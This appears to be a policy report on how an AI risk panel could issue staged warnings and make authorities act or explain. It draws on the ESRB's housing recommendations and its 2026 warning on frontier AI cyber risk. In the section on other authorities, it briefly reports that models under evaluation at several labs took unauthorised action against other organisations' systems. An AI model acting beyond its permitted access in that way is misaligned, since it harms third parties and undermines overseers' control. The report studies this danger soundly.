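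A panel could release a dangerous warning in stages, first sending a private notice with a deadline, then announcing that the warning exists, and finally publishing its content. Not every warning would need these stages. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic found attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both openly. The panel should also publish at once if attackers are already using a flaw, since secrecy would then mostly keep the victims uninformed.

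To warn in private, the panel sends the full warning to the regulator and the few organisations that can reduce the danger, along with the date it will be made public. The recipients can begin repairs before attackers know there is anything to find, and can point out mistakes in the panel's evidence. But everyone else remains exposed without knowing it, and the recipients have time to lobby for softer wording.

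Secrets also become harder to keep as more people share them. If we assume each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking, the risk of a leak is 15% when eight are told and 87% when 100 are told. Someone else may also make the same discovery. If we assume a 2% chance of that each week, the chance is 23% over 13 weeks and 65% over a year. The real chance of rediscovery is not negligible, since two companies separately found weaknesses in cryptography within a few months of each other.

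Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, has long given those companies 90 days to fix what it finds. That seems a reasonable starting point for an ordinary software flaw, but it is too short for a complete change of cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says US federal agencies must finish theirs by 2030. For slow repairs, the panel should base the deadline on how long the most critical systems need.

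Who receives the warning also matters, because an intelligence agency may prefer to use a flaw rather than have everyone repair it. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question no outsider can answer, and argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy. A panel should therefore always warn at least one recipient whose only job is defence, and should tell its counterparts in other countries at the same time.

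**Public statement that a warning exists.** This stops the addressee from quietly burying the warning, and it reduces the advantage of insiders who might trade on it. It also lets people outside the private circle prepare. But December 2026 showed how badly a bare announcement can go. The panel should make this stage short and include everything a reader needs in order to act, even though it leaves out the evidence. An invented example might read:

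"On 4 January we warned the communications regulator about a flaw in telephone network equipment. Network operators should install their supplier's update by 1 February. Customers do not need to do anything. We know of no attacks. We will publish our reasons by 4 April."

The statement has to name the affected equipment, even though this gives attackers a hint, because operators cannot protect equipment that nobody has identified to them. If naming it would be too dangerous, the panel should normally keep the warning private until a repair is ready. The regulator and the companies should also agree to refer all questions to one text, so that nobody has to reconcile an urgent message with a reassuring one.

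If the warning leaks early, the panel should publish its statement the same day, so it needs to have the statement ready when it sends the private notice.

Publishing the content of a warning lets other experts check the panel's reasoning and lets reviewers judge later whether it was right. Organisations that the panel never thought of may also discover that they are affected. But some affected organisations will not have finished their repairs, and a detailed account would help attackers find them. The panel can publish the test results, the probability and the reasons for its judgement while withholding the working method of attack. It should say that it has withheld the method and give a date for reviewing that decision.

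The panel can also prove that it did not revise its warning with hindsight. When it makes the public statement, it can publish a hash of the full document, a short code computed from the text. Changing a single word would change the code, so readers can check the document when the panel releases it. The panel should add random characters to the document before computing the hash, or somebody could guess the text and test the guess against the code.

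The panel will get requests for more time at every stage, and some will be justified. The ESRB's voting rule makes secrecy the default. An AI panel could reverse this by publishing on the announced date unless two-thirds of its members vote for a fixed-length delay. Companies could still get more time for a difficult repair, but they would have to persuade two-thirds of the panel that publishing was more dangerous than waiting.

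## Making the addressee act or explain

A minister can read a clear public warning, agree with it and still do nothing. The EU's act-or-explain rule addresses this problem, but only for the ESRB's recommendations. An authority that receives a public warning can choose whether to publish a response.

### How Article 17 works

The rule is in Article 17 of the ESRB's founding law, whose current text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. The ESRB (2016) filled in the practical details in a handbook for the people who check compliance. The steps are as follows:

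1. The ESRB sends its recommendation with a timetable. Copies go in confidence to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU, the Commission and the EU's three financial supervisory agencies. The drafters should state at this stage what will count as compliance and how much weight each part carries.
2. By the deadline, the addressee fills in a form to report what it has done and "substantiate any inaction". It must answer to the Parliament, the Council and the Commission as well as to the ESRB. A late answer can lower its grade.
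3. A team of assessors from the ESRB's member institutions grades the answer. At least two people assess each addressee, and nobody may assess their own country or employer.
4. Before the team settles on a poor grade, it lets the addressee supply more information.
5. Other assessors check that the grades are consistent, and the ESRB's General Board approves them.
6. The ESRB publishes a summary if the recommendation was public. An addressee that disagrees can ask for an annex recording its disagreement.
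7. If the board finds that an addressee has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction, it informs the Parliament and the Council. When the recommendation is public, the Parliament can invite the ESRB's chair to present the finding, and the addressee can ask to take part in the discussion.

The procedure ends there, and the ESRB has to rely on publicity and pressure from other members.

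The assessors turn their judgements into numbers:

| What the addressee did | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Fully compliant | 1 |
| Almost everything | Largely compliant | 0.75 |
| The most important things | Partially compliant | 0.5 |
| A small part | Materially non-compliant | 0.25 |
| Almost nothing | Non-compliant | 0 |
| Nothing, for good reasons | Inaction sufficiently explained | 1 |
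| Nothing, without good reasons | Inaction insufficiently explained | 0 |

They then take a weighted average of the scores for each part and convert it back into a grade. A country is fully compliant if it scores at least 0.9, largely compliant if it scores at least 0.65, and partially compliant if it scores at least 0.4. In recent housing cases, the substance of the response made up three-quarters of the score for each part. Reporting and proportionality (whether the response suited the size of the risk) made up one-eighth each.

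An addressee that gives a good reason for doing nothing therefore gets the same score as one that does everything asked of it. This is consistent with the rule, which lets addressees choose whether to act or explain, but it makes the grades easy to misread.

### The housing warnings and recommendations

The ESRB has used warnings and recommendations most systematically on housing. In September 2016 it adopted warnings to eight countries about risks such as high household debt and overvalued homes. In both 2019 and 2021, it warned five more countries and sent recommendations to some that it had already warned.

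| Countries | Warning | Was the response enough? | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden | September 2016 | No | June 2019 |
| Austria | September 2016 | No | December 2021 |
| United Kingdom | September 2016 | Yes | None |
| Germany | June 2019 | No | December 2021 |
| Czech Republic, France, Iceland, Norway | June 2019 | Yes | None |
| Bulgaria, Croatia | December 2021 | No | None by the end of 2024 |
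| Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | December 2021 | Yes | None |

All 18 countries tightened their policies after the warnings, according to the ESRB's 2024 reviewers. Most made banks hold more capital or limited how much people could borrow. These measures were enough in eight countries but not in the other ten, eight of which received recommendations. The board decided to look at Bulgaria and Croatia again in early 2025.

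The reviewers write that the warnings "triggered" the tightening, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. The Bank of Finland's *Finland alerted to household debt* explains that several Finnish measures were already in place or on the way when the ESRB published its warning. The reviewers also had no comparison with similar countries that received no warning. Still, action by all 18 is a respectable result for warnings that nobody had to answer. Some governments did answer. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council (2016), the country's macroprudential body, told readers where to find the Danish reply in mid-December 2016, about two weeks after the ESRB published its warning.

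A country could choose the right kind of measure and still do too little. Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, noted in *ESRB recommendation to Sweden for vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector* (2019) that the ESRB considered the measures introduced since 2016 appropriate but still recommended further action.

The duty to act or explain came only with the ESRB's recommendations, years after its warnings. The gap was almost two and a half years for Germany, almost three for the six countries in the first row, and more than five for Austria. House prices move slowly enough that the ESRB can wait to see whether a warning works. If an AI panel waited two and a half years, its recommendation would cover models that most people had stopped using.

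Austria and Germany had both announced new measures by the time the ESRB (2022) published its recommendations in February, ten weeks after adopting them. Austria's legally binding limits on mortgages took effect that August. A new mortgage could not normally exceed 90% of the home's value, run for more than 35 years or take more than 40% of the borrower's income in repayments.

### What the compliance grades hide

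By the end of 2024 the ESRB had graded compliance with 24 recommendations. The reviewers report that addressees complied in 61% of cases, largely complied in 16% and partially complied in 3%. In the remaining 20% they did not act but gave an adequate explanation. Only one jurisdiction had ever been graded non-compliant, on a recommendation about margin calls (demands for more collateral when prices move). The reviewers conclude that the act-or-explain rule works well.

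The percentages depend heavily on how the reviewers counted. They treated each grade for each addressee as one observation, and a recommendation could have from one to 90 addressees. If 90 authorities complied with one easy recommendation, and nine harder recommendations each had a single addressee that refused, the compliance rate would be 91%, even though nine of the ten recommendations had failed.

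A country can also be graded "fully compliant" when it has left much undone. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2024) gave that grade to both Germany and Austria, although the two countries had not carried out three of the six measures. The scores below are calculated from the grades and weights for Germany.

| What the ESRB recommended | What Germany did | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit mortgages relative to the home's value | Set no limit; urged lenders to be careful | Inaction sufficiently explained | 0.97 |
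| Make banks hold more capital | Introduced two capital buffers | Fully compliant | 1.00 |
| Monitor household debt, house prices and lending | Did so, with some poor data | Largely compliant | 0.78 |
| Limit mortgages relative to income, if monitoring showed a need | Set no limit; urged lenders to be careful | Inaction sufficiently explained | 1.00 |

The first two rows count for a third each and the others for a sixth each, so the weighted average is 0.95. Germany scored higher for setting no income limits than for monitoring its housing market imperfectly, so an addressee that cared only about its grade would do better to explain a refusal well than to comply only partly.

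The German explanations were of mixed quality. On home values, the authorities showed that the average new mortgage had fallen from 83% of the home's value in 2019 to 73% in late 2022, although the figures came from a single credit broker. The assessors accepted this but noted that appeals to lenders are unlikely to work as well as limits. On income, the authorities argued that their data were too inconsistent to justify a limit, though the same data suggested that repayments were taking up a growing share of borrowers' incomes. The assessors called inaction "prudent and reasonable", partly because of the economic conditions at the time.

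That may have been right for a housing market that was already slowing. It would be a dangerous precedent for AI, where the data on a new danger will almost always be poor at first. An authority could use the same argument to refuse nearly every early recommendation.

The assessors were also grading Germany's response to a recommendation, not the safety of its housing market. They mention that in 2023 the ESRB had judged that German policy only partially met its criteria. A newspaper reader who saw "fully compliant" would probably not realize this.

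Grades for the six countries that received recommendations in 2019 are just as hard to interpret.

| Country | March 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Denmark | Fully compliant | Largely compliant |
| Sweden | Fully compliant | Largely compliant |
| Belgium | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| Finland | Largely compliant | Partially compliant |
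| Netherlands | Partially compliant | Partially compliant |

In the first round, the ESRB found that the countries had acted on only seven of 17 measures. Denmark had acted on one of four and Sweden on one of three, yet the assessors judged both fully compliant. They accepted that tightening the rules during the pandemic might have deepened the downturn.

A year later, in the ESRB's *Compliance report* (2022), the assessors found that countries had acted on 14 of 19 measures. They no longer accepted the pandemic as an excuse, and they gave more weight to the substance of each response. Three countries' grades fell even though the six countries together had doubled the number of measures they acted on. The grades are therefore a poor guide to how much countries did, but the downgrades are good evidence that the assessors do not simply approve whatever they receive.

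An average score can hide an outright refusal. The Dutch government refused to tighten its limit on mortgages relative to home values, although more than half of first-time buyers' new mortgages exceeded 90% of the home's value. It also refused to change how it calculated the limit on repayments. The assessors graded both refusals "non-compliant", which gives the recommendation covering them a score of about 0.09. But the Netherlands scored 0.41 on a recommendation about legal powers and 1 on one about bank capital, so its average was 0.5, or "partially compliant".

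Only one jurisdiction was ever graded non-compliant overall, but in the 2022 round the assessors graded five individual measures below "partially compliant": two in Denmark, two in the Netherlands and one in Finland. The reviewers' percentages add up to 100% without including any of these five.

The figures show that addressees nearly always reply, and that the ESRB's members usually accept the reply. This is useful, since nobody had to answer the economists who gave warnings before 2008, but it is a much weaker result than the 77% compliance figure suggests.

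### Who gives the grades, and how long it takes

The assessors work for central banks and supervisors that belong to the ESRB. In 2022, the team graded both Luxembourg and the Netherlands, and it included two members from authorities in Luxembourg and one from the Dutch central bank. Members could not grade their own authorities. Luxembourg got the best result and the Netherlands one of the two worst, so the grades show no consistent sign of favouritism.

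Mutual leniency is a more plausible problem, because assessors know that colleagues from other countries may one day grade the assessors' own central banks. The people who graded Germany and Austria in 2024 came from Portugal and from two countries that had been through the process, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The handbook also gives preference to assessors who helped draft the recommendation. They understand it best, but they may also want it to succeed. Outside consultants can do the assessment in exceptional circumstances, and using them more often would help.

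The assessments are slow. The ESRB adopted its recommendations to Germany and Austria in December 2021, asked for reports by the end of June 2023, and published the grades in July 2024. The process took about 31 months, and the assessors used the last 12. The ESRB's *Compliance report September 2023* (2023), the third and final assessment of the six countries with recommendations from 2019, came more than four years after the board adopted those recommendations.

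The delay did less harm than it seems, because Austria and Germany acted long before they received their grades. But a slow grade does nothing to hurry an authority that is refusing to act, since the minister who refused may have left office by the time the grade arrives.

### The ESRB's defence

The ESRB's reviewers argue that the rule achieves more than the grades measure. An authority that expects a recommendation may act early to avoid the embarrassment of receiving one, and that decision is not counted in the statistics. Authorities that face political obstacles at home may even welcome a recommendation, because they can tell their government that the rest of Europe agrees.

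Early action of this kind is plausible but hard to prove, and the reviewers give no example. A case in Finland gives some support to the argument about political cover. The Bank of Finland had been worried about household debt for years. It agreed with the ESRB's 2016 warning and used it to argue that the Finnish authorities needed power to limit mortgages according to what borrowers could afford to repay. The bank's governor has a vote on the ESRB's board, however, so the ESRB was not wholly independent of the bank.

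But after five years of European political support, Finland's central bank still lacked the power it had asked for. In 2019 the ESRB recommended that Finland create the power by July 2021. In late 2021 the government was still finishing a draft law, which left out limits based on income. The assessors lowered Finland's grade.

### Stronger and weaker versions

Other countries use similar rules, with different deadlines and consequences.

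| Version | Who must respond | Deadline | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| British direction | Financial regulators | As the committee directs | Regulators may not refuse |
| British recommendation | Financial regulators | None fixed in general | They must explain publicly |
| US section 120 | A federal financial regulator | 90 days | It must explain in writing to the Council |
| Danish recommendation | The government or another authority | Three months | It must explain |
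| ESRB recommendation | National and EU authorities | Different for each recommendation | Assessors grade the explanation |
| Dutch recommendation | Ministers | None | Members of parliament may question them |

The strongest version is the British direction, an order from the Financial Policy Committee to the regulators to use a particular tool. Parliament has to approve each tool in advance, so elected politicians decide what kind of order the committee may give, and the committee decides when to give it. For everything else the committee makes recommendations. In June 2014 it recommended that loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income should make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. The regulators could have refused, but they introduced the limit that autumn. It helped that the heads of both regulators sat on the committee, whereas a panel of outside experts would not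 include the people it addresses.

In the United States, section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommend stricter standards to a federal regulator. The regulator then has 90 days to adopt them or explain in writing why not. The Council used this power on money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and are treated by many savers like bank accounts. Investors had rushed to withdraw from these funds in September 2008.

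In August 2012 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the funds, found that three of the five commissioners would not support her reforms. That November the Council published proposed recommendations for comment. The Commission then proposed its own rules in 2013 and adopted them in 2014. The Council never made its recommendations final, so the 90-day period never began.

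This is a better example of early action than any the ESRB's reviewers offer, because a stalled regulator began to act once a recommendation was on its way. But other things also changed, including the Commission's membership, and the reform still took almost two years from the Council's proposal. The rule has been used only once in 15 years, which suggests that a good rule achieves little if the body rarely invokes it.

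A government can simply decline a recommendation, as Denmark's did. In June 2021 its Systemic Risk Council made two recommendations that affected housing. The minister for industry, business and financial affairs agreed to make banks rebuild a capital buffer. But he refused the measure that homeowners would have noticed, which would have limited interest-only mortgages (on which borrowers initially repay none of the loan) to people borrowing less than 60% of their home's value.

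The government's reasons were that credit had grown only moderately since 2008, household debt was below its pre-crisis level relative to GDP, and average loans had stayed fairly stable relative to home values and incomes. But household debt was 247% of income, the highest in Europe, and the government itself called this a vulnerability. The Danish rule had produced an explanation, and the European rule added an outside review, in which the ESRB's assessors found the explanation inadequate in 2022. Neither rule could make the minister change his mind, and Denmark's overall grade was still "largely compliant".

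The Dutch arrangement is weaker. The ESRB recommended requiring Dutch ministers to act on the advice of the national Financial Stability Committee or explain why not. The government replied that this would not fit the Dutch constitution. Instead, the committee's recommendations go to parliament, where members can question the responsible minister. The ESRB's assessors accepted the constitutional argument but found the alternative insufficient. An AI panel could meet the same objection in some countries, and it would then need a firm date for the parliamentary debate.

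Belgium's central bank applies the comply-or-explain principle directly to companies. Since January 2020 it has expected mortgage lenders to limit risky loans to certain shares of their lending. Lenders with at least 0.5% of the market must report their figures and explain any breach of the limits. The ESRB's assessors found that new mortgages seemed to have improved, although lenders to landlords had exceeded the limits by a wide margin in late 2020, mostly with acceptable explanations. A regulator that received a recommendation from an AI panel could treat developers the same way.

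### A draft clause for AI

A law creating an AI panel could combine the best of these rules. The draft below sets deadlines in days because a danger from AI may grow much faster than a housing boom.

| Part | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The panel shall send each recommendation to one authority with the legal power to carry it out, and a copy to parliament. If several authorities need to act, each shall receive its own recommendation. |
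| Deadline | Within 14 days, the addressee shall tell the panel and parliament what it will do and by when, or why it will not act. If two-thirds of the panel's members vote that serious harm could occur sooner, the addressee has 3 days. |
| What counts as action | The addressee acts if it does what the panel recommended or achieves the same result by other means. Urging companies to be careful is not enough. |
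| What an explanation must contain | The addressee shall state which of the panel's facts or estimates it disputes, what the measure would cost, and what evidence would change its decision. If it relies on a lack of data, it shall give a date for obtaining them and name a precaution it will take until then. |
| Who judges | Three reviewers, whom the national audit office appoints for fixed terms, shall judge the reply within 14 days. They may not belong to the panel or work for the addressee or an AI developer. |
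| After a poor explanation | The addressee has 7 days to improve its reply. If the reviewers still find it inadequate, they shall publish their reasons. Within 21 days, the responsible minister shall appear before a parliamentary committee and either order the measure or sign a public refusal. |
| Secrecy | If publication would help an attacker, the addressee and the reviewers shall give their full reasons to a closed parliamentary committee and publish a summary. |

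The clause names one authority because shared responsibility is easy to avoid. The ESRB grades a country as a whole, even when its central bank has acted and a ministry has refused. The Dutch central bank's full marks on bank capital raised the country's grade, although the government had done little to earn it.

Fourteen days should be enough for a serious answer, because the addressee needs to decide only whether it accepts the panel's case and when it will act. The reply can be brief, and the measure itself can take longer. The addressee should already have had some contact with the panel, and few recommendations will come as a complete surprise. This should reduce the risk that an authority in a hurry will refuse by reflex or promise something vague.

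The reviewers should be independent of both the panel and the addressee. The addressee cannot fairly judge its own excuse, and panel members will find it hard to accept that their advice was wrong. People from an audit office could do the review even though they may know little about AI, because they would check whether the addressee had answered the panel's main points and supported its own claims, not decide how dangerous a model is. They could also hire technical help. They should be able to send back a recommendation that is too vague to carry out.

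The panel should publish a separate result for each measure it recommended, not an average. Four categories would be enough: the addressee acted, explained well, explained badly or did not reply. A good explanation should count as a success for the system, because the panel will often be wrong. If the addressee shows that a model cannot do what the panel feared, the panel should withdraw its recommendation.

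Lawmakers could go further and let the measure take effect automatically after a poor explanation, which would prevent a minister from stalling until it is too late to act. But most of the events a panel rightly warns about at a probability of 5% or 10% will not happen, and the panel's members do not answer to voters. Under the British model, Parliament could compromise by approving a short list of temporary measures in advance, such as a 30-day delay in releasing a model to new customers, and letting only those take effect automatically.

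Requiring ministers to sign a refusal is milder, but a minister may then approve a bad recommendation just to avoid blame later. The panel can reduce this risk by estimating what each measure would cost and by making few recommendations. If it sent one every week, ministers would leave the replies to junior staff and the signature would mean little.

It is harder to decide whether a warning alone should require a reply. If it did, the addressee could not ignore the warning while the panel worked out a remedy, which took the ESRB years in the housing cases. But if every warning started a formal procedure, cautious members might vote for fewer of them. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short public reply to each warning within 14 days, and to have reviewers judge only the replies to recommendations. The panel could also send a warning and a recommendation on the same day when it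 already knows what should be done.

We can test this procedure on the earlier recommendation that a health minister require hospitals to have offline copies of patient records by 31 March 2027. Suppose the panel sends it on 10 December 2026, and the minister refuses on 24 December because nobody knows how many hospitals already have such copies. On 7 January the reviewers find this inadequate, because the minister has given no date for finding out and no precaution in the meantime. The minister has until 14 January to improve the reply. An offer to survey hospitals by the end of January and have the ten largest make copies immediately might well satisfy the reviewers. If the minister offers nothing new and the reviewers reject the reply on 14 January, the parliamentary hearing must take place by 4 February, which leaves hospitals eight weeks to make the copies.

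## The ESRB's 2026 warning about frontier AI and cyber risk

On 25 June 2026 the ESRB adopted a warning that the most advanced AI models had become a source of systemic risk to the EU's financial system. Unlike its earlier warnings, this one required a board of mostly central bankers to judge evidence about what AI models can do.

### The evidence

The ESRB's warning doesn't name any models or cite any tests, but a longer note the ESRB published with it does. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples and cites test results from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the main test, a model attacks a simulated company network. It has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20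 hours.

The ESRB reports that the newest models could complete every step, while models from the end of 2025 completed 34% on average. This sets the best attempts of the new models against the average attempt of the old ones. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%. Like for like, the average had roughly doubled in a few months, which is alarming enough. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

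A bigger problem is that the simulated network had no active defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and large banks' systems are presumably among the better defended. The ESRB's description of the test doesn't mention any of this.

AISI also found that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI separately estimates models' time horizon for hacking, the length of task they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, so this was a capability jump.

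The size of the jump is hard to estimate because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI, the ESRB's main source, thought it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The ESRB treated the question as settled when it called the change "an inflection point in terms of AI capability".

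The warning also leaves out some of the note's caution. In the note, the ESRB writes that models are "reported" to have these abilities and that data on real-world use are limited. A footnote explains that "fully automated" means somebody can build the model into a process that then runs without people, not that the model handles the entire attack by itself. In the warning, the ESRB simply describes the models as "able to carry out fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". An official who read only the warning would think the evidence was firmer than it was.

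Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published two weeks before the board adopted its warning, describes sceptics' view that Anthropic was exaggerating. Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is hardly reassuring for a bank supervisor, because if two companies have reached the same ability within weeks, it is less likely to be peculiar to one model, and other companies will probably follow.

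### How an attack would spread

The ESRB makes a stronger case when it explains how harm would reach the financial system. It starts with software repairs. A supplier needs time to fix a newly discovered flaw, and banks then test the patch before installing it. Frontier models make both stages harder because they find more flaws and can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, has warned that attackers can now do this within 30 minutes, according to *ECB summons banks over AI cybersecurity risks*. A bank that spends two days testing a patch is therefore exposed for most of that time.

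Suppose a bank can test and install 10 critical patches a week and normally needs to install eight. If AI raises that need to 25 a week, the backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 120 after eight weeks. The bank might install 20 a week by cutting its tests short, which would hold the backlog to 40, but a bad patch could then bring down its payment systems. The ESRB gives the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update from a security company cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

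Because banks share so much technology, one flaw in a widely used program could let attackers into many of them at once. Attacks on payment and settlement systems would be especially dangerous, since nothing can easily replace those systems. After news of an attack, customers may also move their money to larger banks or to other countries, which would hurt banks that were not attacked.

The ESRB worked through three invented scenarios.

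| Scenario | Attackers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of trust | Criminal groups, some with links to states | They steal from small banks, funds and crypto firms. Authorities have to step in at one bank, and customers move to larger ones. |
| Espionage | Intelligence services of highly capable states | Within three months they are inside most large EU banks and financial authorities. Services keep running while secrets leak. |
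| Disruption of core infrastructure | A state with second-tier cyber abilities | It attacks payment and settlement systems simultaneously, spreads disinformation and leaks the model to criminals. |

The board gave no probabilities for these scenarios and presented them only as aids to discussion. But a supervisor with a limited budget would defend differently against thieves than against spies, and would want to know which to expect first.

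The weakest part of the argument is the claim that attackers will keep a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. The ESRB supports it by listing what slows defenders down, such as testing rules, dependence on suppliers and old systems that were not designed to be secure. These constraints are real, but the ESRB did not measure their effect, and AISI notes that defenders had also reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

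### An addressee too broad to answer

According to the ESRB's *Warnings* page, the warning went to "all institutions of the European Union and its Member States". These include the European Commission, 27 governments, every financial supervisor and many bodies with no role in finance. With so many addressees, none has to feel responsible for replying.

The requests were similarly broad. The ESRB wanted operators to review their cybersecurity, supervisors to make sure payment systems were well protected, and banks' boards to commit to reducing the risk. All of this is sensible, but the ESRB set no deadline or measure of success.

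The warning's most distinctive request was for measures to give the EU access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had let selected organisations use their latest cyber models under controlled conditions, to find and repair flaws before attackers did. Most were American at first. Some EU institutions later gained access, but Anthropic then withdrew it, citing US export controls. European banks were being told to prepare for attacks using models that most of them could not use to defend themselves. The EU could not fix this alone, because the decision depended partly on the US government, which the ESRB has no power to address.

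On 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, the ECB, as bank supervisor, published a letter to the chief executives of the large euro area banks, of which it supervises about 111. Global Relay's *ECB urges eurozone banks to step up action on AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the letter gave them until 31 October to submit plans for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. Unlike the letter, the ESRB's warning named no recipients and set no specific task or deadline.

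The warning and the letter must have been prepared together, because the text the board adopted in June already mentions the ECB's request. The warning therefore shouldn't be credited with producing the letter. The EU's three supervisory agencies for banks, insurers and markets also issued a supporting statement the same day, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). This coordination probably did more good than better wording would have. An AI panel could copy it by sharing a draft with one supervisor who is ready to write to companies on the day the panel publishes.

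### From first evidence to publication

In December 2025, before Mythos was public, the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee published a report on AI and systemic risk. In her foreword to the ESRB's *Annual Report 2025*, Christine Lagarde credits the committee with showing how technological change could amplify existing weaknesses or create new ones. That description is broad enough to include AI-assisted hacking, but it does not predict it.

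Anything the scientists foresaw had little visible effect on the board's assessment three months later. The overview of risks as of March 2026 cites AI as a reason share prices had risen and might fall sharply. It covers cyberattacks separately, without mentioning AI.

The public evidence then arrived quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | 0 |
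| 7 May | The IMF warns about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | 30 |
| 13 May | AISI publishes its estimates of the trend | 36 |
| 25 June | The ESRB adopts its warning | 79 |
| 7 July | The ESRB publishes the warning, and the ECB its letter to banks | 91 |
| 31 October | Banks' plans are due | 207 |

The ESRB acted quickly by its own standards. It decided on the warning at its first quarterly assessment after the announcement and published it 12 days later. It had held back its housing warnings for two to three months. But the models were also improving. If their time horizon for hacking had kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown by about 55% before the warning came out. By the end of October, when the banks would only just have finished their plans, it would have been 2.7 times as long as in April.

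A panel with access to AISI's unpublished work could have acted sooner. AISI had its 4.7-month estimate in February, before Mythos Preview was public and before the ESRB rated cyber risk as only "elevated" in March. The estimate was a good reason to ask AI companies what their next models could do, though it would not have justified the June warning on its own.

### What other financial authorities said

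The IMF published a blog post seven weeks before the ESRB adopted its warning. In it, the IMF named both models and said that offensive abilities were outpacing defensive tools, according to Blockport's *IMF*. Naming the models was an improvement on the general language the IMF had used before 2008.

The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that AI agents would probably soon find cyber vulnerabilities and chain them together. The Bank published a report on frontier AI and financial institutions on the same day as the ESRB's warning (PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*).

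The strongest language came from the Financial Stability Board, whose chair, Andrew Bailey, told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 31 August that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He asked financial and technology companies to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) points out that models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had by then taken unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. The ESRB's warning covers only people who use models to attack, so two months after its adoption it already missed part of the danger.

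In November the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) again listed rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers among the risks from AI.

The many warnings were not independent of one another. The IMF and the ESRB pointed to models from the same two companies. Some of the institutions also share leaders, since Lagarde leads both the ECB and the ESRB, and Bailey is both governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board. The agreement among the warnings shows that senior officials took the danger seriously, but it adds little to the evidence about what the models can do.

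### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks increased after the warning. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

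Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. People think many of the breaches involved AI, but the count alone doesn't show how many did. A single flaw in popular software could also produce hundreds of reports.

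On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These reports support part of the ESRB's warning. The board expected attacks to become faster and more numerous as costs fell, and they did. It also expected attackers to get hold of capable models, and the British agency describes something similar in its account of open models and resold access.

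The board had also predicted more sophisticated attacks, but the British evidence suggests otherwise. If the autumn's attackers used familiar methods, and ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of them, they were mostly doing old things with less effort. They may not have needed anything like Mythos. None of the three reports describes banks or payment systems failing simultaneously, which would make this a systemic crisis. The attacks so far resemble the early part of the ESRB's mildest scenario. They are a reason to spend on faster repairs and basic security, which is roughly what the ECB asked banks to plan for, but they are weak evidence that the worst scenario is close.

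The weaknesses that the companies' models found in cryptography are a more worrying sign of new methods. They became public in the same week as the FBI's warning, and nobody has reported that attackers are using them.

It is much harder to tell what the warning's addressees did. For each set of housing warnings, the ESRB gave the countries time to respond and later published their responses. Its entry for the 2026 warning contains only the press release, the warning and the note. Clancy (2026) reports in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that in early December authorities were still being urged to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The next day the ESRB again raised the alarm about financial stability and included cyberattacks and AI among the dangers (iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό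 χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026)).

### What AI scientists could have added

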